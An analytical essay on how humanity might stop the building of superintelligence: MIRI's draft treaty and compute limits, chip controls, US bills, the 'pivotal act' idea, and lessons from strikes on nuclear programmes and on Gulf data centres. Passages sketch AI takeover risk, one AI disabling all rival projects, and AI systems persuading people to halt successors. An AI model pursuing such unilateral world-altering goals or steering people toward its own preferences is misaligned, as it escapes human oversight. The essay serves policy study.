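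Members would also rely on their intelligence services, on whistleblowers, to whom they would offer asylum, and on inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. A serious weakness of the inspections is that the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In MIRI's version, the United States and China, the two main suspects, would in practice have to rely on spying on each other.

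Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start may take "Protective Actions". These range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military action against AI hardware. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not take territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. Most treaties leave such terms implicit, but Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think a clear threat deters better.

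A single member can judge the evidence and attack without a vote. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States and China could presumably block any finding against themselves. Countries outside the agreement have not promised to refrain from retaliating. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argue that the speed of the danger may justify "pre-emptive" action. In stricter usage, bombing a data centre that has not yet produced anything dangerous is preventive rather than pre-emptive, so the legal claim is weak.

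A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then worked on superintelligence. Threats of this kind do not always work. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect to need it until people learn how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems (how to reliably give AI the goals its makers intend) and have a track record going back years.

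The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running, an assumption that is less safe now. If they could, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models, which is far more intrusive and may be impossible. By 2026 the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to an open letter from their employees that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If the companies are right, an agreement signed today would need rules on the use of models that already exist.

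Since the political will for the agreement is missing, Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then exchange confidential data about their most powerful systems and test methods of verification before accepting limits. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, advised against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation was already out of hand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the same institute, MIRI, favours a middle course in which governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means for a halt, and use it later.

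### Why the limits have to keep falling

A fixed limit on training would gradually stop working even if everyone obeyed it, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous system that needs N operations today would need N/3ᵗ after t years.

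This matters most for small clusters. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A 16-chip cluster takes about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes cheating impractical at first. The table shows what would happen if efficiency kept improving at the old rate.

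| Years from now | What a run of 10²⁴ operations could match, in today's terms | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 9 days |

To keep the original protection, the members would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters to a third each year, which would bring it down to a single chip after about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

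That is their reason for restricting research as well as training. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, a hundredfold gain would take about 25 years instead of four. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery in a secret laboratory could undermine the limits with little warning.

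The members would therefore have to keep renewing the ban, and the draft makes this hard. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the United States and China disagreed, the old limit would return and grow weaker every year. The proposed limit has already weakened. If the trend has held, a run of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 can achieve about as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁴ could when the draft appeared, and the draft was meant to rule out runs of that size.

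### What a lasting ban would take

Scher and colleagues want to hold AI back for decades. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask the harder question of how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. One possibility is a ban on research that makes AI more capable. To last that long, the ban would have to be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody able to end it has enough reason to do so.

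It is hard to decide what a ban should cover. Allowing today's systems and banning anything at human level would require people to give up the least, but the boundary would be fuzzy. A ban on all machine learning, in which software learns from data, would be clearer but would require them to give up more. The most radical option would be to ban artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. A clearer ban would therefore give people more reason to abandon it, because they would lose more by keeping it.

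Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to getting a ban. There is no global agreement that AI threatens humanity's existence. Governments and companies are strongly tempted to build it, and the temptation grows as economies come to depend on it. Even if everyone agreed about the danger, developers would still be racing each other.

They describe several ways past these obstacles. People might think it through, as they eventually did about chattel slavery, or rulers might ban AI to protect their own position. AI systems that did not want more powerful successors might persuade people to stop. Accidents might also work, if people saw them as a reason to stop rather than as faults engineers can fix. Small accidents are likely but change few minds, and the larger ones that would change more are less likely.

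Disasters and visible harm have stopped or slowed some technologies but not others. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979 held back nuclear power in the United States for decades. Yet road accidents kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and nobody has banned cars. None of the successful cases has held a technology back for a thousand years, and the American pause in building reactors has already weakened, since two new ones in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. Efficiency gains would also compound over such a long period. Even if a ban held them to 1% a year, the computation needed for a dangerous system would fall about 20,000-fold in a thousand years.

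An unlikely ban may still reduce the risk considerably. Cappelen and colleagues suppose that humanity survives if any one of four things works: technical limits on AI, a ban, alignment, or human oversight of misaligned systems. One of their imaginary forecasters gives these chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the previous ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. Without any chance of a ban, it would be 68%. These figures are only illustrative, and for someone more confident in alignment, a ban would reduce the risk by far fewer percentage points.

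MIRI's plan avoids the thousand-year problem only if alignment is eventually solved. If it never is, the members would have to either let the ban lapse or keep it forever.

### Controlling chips and other inputs

Chips are easier to control than ideas because few companies can make the best ones. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. The governments that host these companies could restrict the supply without waiting for the rest of the world.

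The United States already does this to some extent, with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. But export controls usually aim to keep a rival behind. They don't restrict what the leading country builds, so on their own they affect who might build a superintelligence first more than whether anyone does.

Enforcing a ban by controlling chips requires knowing where all of them are. Under MIRI's draft, members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. They would have to track new chips from the factory onwards and also find the old ones, since a secret project could use chips its government bought years before. Intelligence services can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips by its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and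 one with fewer than 100 may be very difficult to find.

Inspectors would then need to check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work that operators reported. Slow cables between chips would also hamper training while still letting operators run finished models, because training needs much faster connections with the methods of 2025. This would stop working if someone found a good way to train over slow connections, so the draft restricts research into it.

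In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building the limits into the chips themselves, much as phones have built-in security. He would cap the computation used for running AI as well as for training it, so that no system could become too fast. This would help with the danger from finished models, which MIRI's draft largely leaves aside. But the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip features able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. Until such features exist, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off.

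AI development also needs land, power and buildings. A bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March 2026 would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would slow data centre growth in only one country and leave the existing centres there running.

All these controls depend on the supply chain staying narrow and on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of computation. China is developing its own chip industry, and if many countries could make good chips, there would be no small group of suppliers to control. If efficiency kept improving, dangerous AI might eventually need too little computation for these controls to prevent it.

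### National laws and voluntary halts

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In June he signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, but the order gives the government no power to halt anything.

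Even a strict national law would not bind companies in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The strongest argument for a national law is therefore that it might lead to an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek such agreements, and a country that had already stopped could more credibly ask others to stop. Opponents can reply that it would have given up some of its bargaining power.

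Companies could also choose to stop. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The biologists were a fairly small community with little money at stake, whereas AI companies compete for an enormous market.

The leaders of these companies have become more willing to discuss slowing down since the failed 2023 call for a pause. In a 2024 interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that governments can make industries give up profits in an emergency but that AI had not yet caused one. In 2026 he signed the employees' open letter, as did chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to MIRI, more than a thousand employees have called for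 a possible slowdown.

The letter points out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. It does not commit anyone to slow down. Without those tools, a voluntary halt would last only until one company suspected another of cheating.

### Banning something nobody can define

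A common objection to all these measures is that nobody can ban something that does not exist and that nobody can define. The first part of this objection is weaker than the second. Scher and colleagues cite an international protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted it to stop such weapons from coming into use. But the protocol covers devices designed for a purpose, while a developer might create a superintelligence by accident.

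Defining it is harder. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a press release with a narrower definition, in which the AI has to exceed human performance across most domains. A model at human level might be illegal under the first wording and legal under the second, so the difference could decide whether products already on sale are legal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

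MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition. The draft therefore has members assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. In practice the rule restricts computation, which inspectors can measure before a system exists. Another US Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses computation to define its category of advanced AI, which begins at 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill summaries on Congress Docket.

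Regulating inputs answers the objection, but computation is only a rough guide to danger, so a limit will stop some harmless large models and miss any dangerous small one. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They can still defend a limit on inputs on the grounds that a cautious limit in roughly the right place is better than none. People who think the danger is remote will mostly notice the harmless projects it stops.

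### Sabotage and strikes

Yudkowsky put military force at the centre of this debate with an essay in Time magazine in March 2023. Campaigners had just asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and for a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

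Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, and that he opposed attacks by individuals. MIRI's Protective Actions develop the same idea with more restraints, such as requiring that force be proportionate and used only as a last resort.

Sabotage or a strike can damage hardware and delay a project, but it risks war. It cannot remove what the researchers know, it comes too late once a finished model has been copied elsewhere, and it works only against projects that others can find. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips into a few declared sites makes them easier to disable, but a government that expected an attack would have a reason to hide some of them. How long the delay lasts depends on how fast the target can rebuild and whether the attack makes it more determined. Past strikes on nuclear sites offer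 some evidence on both.

Force has a narrower use in prevention than in deterrence between rivals. Its purpose is to enforce rules that most countries have already accepted. Without such rules, other states would struggle to tell whether an attack was meant to protect everyone or to protect the attacker's lead.

### Using one AI to stop all the others

The most extreme proposal is a "pivotal act", in which the first developer to get a very powerful AI under control would use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He meant it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a literal plan. The reasoning is that other developers would be only months behind the first, and if governments had not stopped them by then, sooner or later one of them would be careless.

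The plan requires an AI that is both powerful enough to overrule the rest of the world and safe enough to trust with the job. Yudkowsky himself doubted that a weak and therefore safe system could do anything so decisive. But if developers knew how to make a powerful system safe, much of the original reason for prevention would be gone, and the remaining danger would come from developers who did not use the method.

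Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that the idea does harm before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors by force gives them reason to fear it, to hurry and to refuse to cooperate on safety. He also worried about the plan's effect on the laboratory's own culture. He thought the argument for the plan was mistaken too, because even if the world needs someone to stop dangerous AI projects, it does not follow that one company has to do so alone. Developers could instead help show how dangerous the technology was and leave enforcement to governments and other institutions.

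A defender can fairly answer that governments have had warnings and done little, but Tan's model suggests that Critch is right about the race. If the winner will disable all its rivals' work, coming second is worse than before, and the incentive to deploy an unsafe system first is stronger. The plan would also give a single company the kind of decisive strategic advantage that many supporters of prevention fear. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, between one and ten people would probably control an aligned superintelligence.

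## What past preventive attacks achieved

No government has openly attacked an AI project to stop it, so the closest evidence on whether force can prevent a technology comes from nuclear weapons. Since 1942, several states have bombed, sabotaged or invaded other countries to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the countries attacked has built one. But an attack prevented a weapon only if the target would otherwise have built it, and some of these countries probably would not have.

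### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the Osirak research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly that year that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core in explosions at a French factory. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had ever run. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of attacks on nuclear sites.

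Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the Osiraq raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as many as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), argued that it caused very little delay. The reactor was a type that makes plutonium inefficiently, and estimates of its output varied by a factor of eight.

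| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The most sophisticated bomb designs need five kilograms of plutonium, and Iraq might have needed more. It would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing. French technicians worked at the site every day, and international inspectors were due every two to four weeks. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for a single bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off. Roger Richter, a former inspector, objected that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it had for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Reiter answered that some French technicians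 stayed through those months, and that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreigners.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the secret work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to scatter and disguise their buildings.

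In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. The raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. Reiter had thought it "probably an overstatement" to say that the weapons programme began only after the raid, but her findings suggest it was only a slight overstatement. Interviews with Jafar and other scientists, summarised by the Arms Control Association, describe the effort before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized". Israel's fear had some basis, though. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later got a better reactor that no one inspected.

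Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid on Osirak. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and it had not mastered enrichment when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not worked out how to build a warhead either, so Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 with either material.

The raid therefore deserves little credit for the fact that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and the war began because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. Without them, by one estimate Reiter cites, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, West Point professor Scott Silverstone calls this kind of result the preventive war paradox, in which the military operation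 succeeds but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

### Syria in 2007 and Iraq in 2003

Syria is the best evidence that an attack can work. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently so that inspectors would learn less. As Fuhrmann recounts, Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, expecting "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Few leaders condemned Israel after the attack.

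Syria has not built a bomb since, and the raid probably deserves some of the credit. Syria had one important site and relied on foreign help to build it. Braut-Hegghammer argues in her brief that a country at this early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find anyone willing to sell it the technology. But Syria was also a long way from a weapon. It would have needed to separate the plutonium from the used fuel and design a warhead, and a civil war began in 2011. Islamic State later overran the region where the reactor had stood, so the raid may also have prevented the group from capturing a reactor, a danger nobody had in mind in 2007.

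In 2002 the Bush administration made the use of force against emerging weapons programmes official policy. Reiter argues that faith in such attacks rested largely on the supposed success at Osirak. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. The invasion therefore does not explain why Iraq had no bomb.

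UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme before the invasion forced them out. Many officials discounted their reports, probably partly because inspectors had failed for years to detect Iraq's secret work after Osirak, which came to light only after the 1991 war. To people who remembered this, a lack of evidence in 2003 could look like good concealment.

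### Iran

Iran has faced almost every form of prevention short of occupation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and Western governments say that Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran says its work has always been peaceful. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which researchers and journalists have traced to the United States and Israel, took over the controls of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant and made them spin until they broke. It may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

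A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. It began to unravel after President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% used in weapons and enough, with further enrichment, for about ten bombs. It is less clear whether Iran meant to build any. The IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports, and IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day.

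On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States joined. The strikes hit Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and Trump declared the programme "obliterated". In November the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get nuclear weapons, but that a country with enough knowledge and technology can rebuild. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and they attacked nuclear sites again during the war. The heaviest fighting wound down in April without a settlement. As of 4 December an American naval blockade was still in place and Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said that day that it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again once it had a new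 government.

Iran's nuclear programme may be badly damaged. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But Iran has been building quickly at a mountain site between Isfahan and Natanz, where it began clearing ground in December 2025 and was tunnelling by late April 2026. A Washington research institute thinks the site may be for missiles or other major weapons but does not rule out a nuclear purpose, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports.

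Inspectors can no longer settle the question. In November 2026 they could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026). *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, because Iran had failed to meet its obligations, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Iran refuses to let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war ends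 permanently.

Iran has no known bomb, but it had none before the strikes, and there was no clear sign that its leaders had decided to build one. The bombing almost certainly made a bomb harder to build, but it also gave Iran a stronger motive to build one and left the outside world without its best means of finding out whether it was doing so. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacks could push programmes underground and create a false sense of security, and that in a country as advanced as Iran they might speed up the work. No public evidence shows that the strikes sped up Iran's work, but with inspectors shut out, there may be little chance of detecting it.

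### The studies by Fuhrmann and Kreps

The political scientists Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected all the attacks on nuclear facilities they could find since 1941, along with the cases where a government seriously considered attacking and did not. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), a working paper they published in a journal the following year, uses the cases up to 2000 to examine when states attack. Governments were more likely to attack or consider it when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had different foreign policy interests. The estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. According to FORRT's record of the paper, in a database of attempts to repeat published results, another team reran the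 analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the arithmetic but not the judgments about which cases to include.

They also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter governments. Fuhrmann's own survey describes cases that don't fit this finding. Bush turned down the Syrian raid partly because of the political damage it could do, and India gave up plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because its officials feared international condemnation. The general pattern may still hold, but fear of condemnation clearly mattered in some decisions.

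Their second study covered 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that those in peacetime modestly delayed the target's programme. Attacks during wars were less effective, because bombers missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The Allied campaign against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway is typical. The first raid, in 1942, failed, and a large bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi sites escaped because the United States did not know they existed.

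The finding about peacetime attacks rests on few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) points out that there had been only two since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar, and scholars still argue about the first. Both attacks hit countries that had put their main facilities in one place and needed foreign help. France refused to rebuild Osirak after the raid. The attacks that delayed a programme came long before a weapon was close, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

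In 2012 they thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and the bombing came a year later, roughly the order their theory would predict. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had scattered its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild quickly. The missing uranium and the plant that inspectors cannot find support much of this. Iran has not rebuilt the damaged sites, but a government that expects more bombs has good reason not to.

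### Attacks that governments decided against

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that China would soon have a nuclear weapon and that its communist government would then behave more aggressively. His administration considered destroying the key nuclear plants with Taiwanese saboteurs or even tactical nuclear weapons. It decided against attacking, partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

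China has not used a nuclear weapon in the 62 years since its first test, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after that test. Fuhrmann and Kreps consider fears that authoritarian states will be reckless with the bomb to be generally overblown. China's record supports their view, though a danger that never materialised may still have been real. The peace was not always secure, since the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969. Restraint turned out well for the United States. But the world had decades to get used to a nuclear-armed China, so the example is less reassuring about superintelligence to someone who believes that the first one built could end human control.

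Other countries also got the bomb after attacks on their programmes were planned or considered but not carried out. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after India had called off its plans to bomb the nuclear site at Kahuta. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme but reached a diplomatic agreement instead. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Israel got the bomb although Egypt had planned to destroy its main nuclear facility in 1967.

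Comparing countries that were attacked with countries that were not can make attacks look more effective than they were, because governments do not choose their targets at random. Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked and have no known bombs, while China, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel were not attacked and all built them. But Israel bombed Iraq and Syria when each had one vulnerable reactor and no quick way to hit back, whereas an attack on North Korea could have started a war that killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Some of the countries that escaped attack were harder to stop, and might have got the bomb even after an attack. Syria might never have got one even without the attack.

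### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel started the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* calls this one of the first direct hits on a major cloud company's data centre in a war. Iran was retaliating, not trying to hold back AI, so the strikes are much better evidence of how well data centres survive an attack than of whether an attack could stop an AI project.

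Iranian drone strikes damaged the structure of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Guards, fences and cameras protect data centers against intruders but not drones. Amazon designs each region so that other sites can take over if one fails, but the drones had impaired two of the three sites in the Emirates. Amazon said at the time that recovery would take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*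 (2026).

Most of the sites' work could continue elsewhere. Amazon told customers to restore their data from backups and move to other regions, and the disruption stayed local. Some customers lost data permanently, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. The strikes also had wider effects on investment. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a huge complex planned for Abu Dhabi, where it was due to be the first tenant. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates were considering putting data centres underground, as Iran had done with some of its nuclear work.

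### What carries over to AI

Like a reactor, a large training run needs a big, expensive site that is hard to hide, and the Amazon strikes suggest that repairs could take many months. But Iraq and Syria each had one essential site, while Amazon runs data centres in 39 regions of the world. A company or government that lost one training cluster could move the work to another if it had spare chips, as Amazon's customers moved theirs. An attacker would have to keep hitting sites to stop the work, and the experience with Iran suggests that this can turn into a war.

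Cutting off supplies may matter more than destroying buildings. The most lasting damage to Iraq's reactor programme came from France's refusal to replace the reactor. A similar approach to AI would rely less on bombing and more on denying a country chips after an attack, or perhaps instead of one. It would work best against a country that has to import its chips, as Iraq had to import its reactor. Iran relied much less on foreign help, and China is trying to become much less dependent on other countries for chips.

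The comparison between AI and nuclear programs is weakest when it comes to copying. Inspectors can weigh uranium, yet nobody outside Iran can now say where 440.9 kilograms of it are. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, and no inspector could count the copies its owners had made before a strike.

Knowledge survives an attack in both cases, and in AI it keeps reducing the hardware a project needs. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimated, a developer that took two years to replace a bombed cluster would then need only about a ninth of the computation for the same job. Iraq gained nothing comparable from its wait. An attack on an AI project would therefore gain less time than the cost of repairs suggests, unless other countries used the delay to agree on limits or solve the safety problem.

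The nuclear record suggests that an attacker would do best to strike early, before the target has built several sites and trained people who could rebuild them. But that is also when evidence of the danger is weakest. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and many governments condemned Israel for bombing it. A data centre would look even more innocent, since a building that could train a dangerous model might also be running a bank's payments and a university's email.

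## What a nonevent can and cannot prove

Suppose a government bombed a data centre, or signed a treaty that closed it, and no AI catastrophe followed. Its leaders would want credit. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) tells a fable about this kind of claim in *The last word on Y2K*. Just before the year 1000, a rumour spread in a German town that the new age would bring rats. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, and no rats came when the century turned. The city fathers complained that they had paid for nothing. The preventers answered that there were no rats because they had prevented them.

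Neither supporters nor critics of prevention can win the argument by pointing out that no catastrophe happened. But we can work out how much its absence should change someone's mind, which depends heavily on what that person believed beforehand.

### How far quiet should change a belief

Let h be the chance that a real danger would have struck by now if nobody had acted. As in the decision rule, let e be the chance that the action stops a real danger. A real danger strikes only if it comes due and gets past the defence, which has probability h(1 − e). The chance of quiet is therefore

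1 − h(1 − e) if the danger is real, and

1 if it is not.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given evidence, multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two numbers. Suppose someone thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not, and h is 0.8.

| Prevention | Chance of quiet if the danger is real | Belief in the danger after quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0) | 20% | about 17% |
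| Moderate (e = 0.5) | 60% | about 38% |
| Strong (e = 0.95) | 96% | about 49% |

If nobody tried to prevent a catastrophe, its absence is good evidence that there was little to fear. After strong prevention, its absence is almost no evidence, because a catastrophe was very unlikely whether or not the danger was real. Calm years under a strict ban therefore don't prove that the ban was unnecessary. They don't prove that the danger was real either. Calm is never more likely with a real danger than without one, so it can leave belief in the danger unchanged or lower it, but not raise it.

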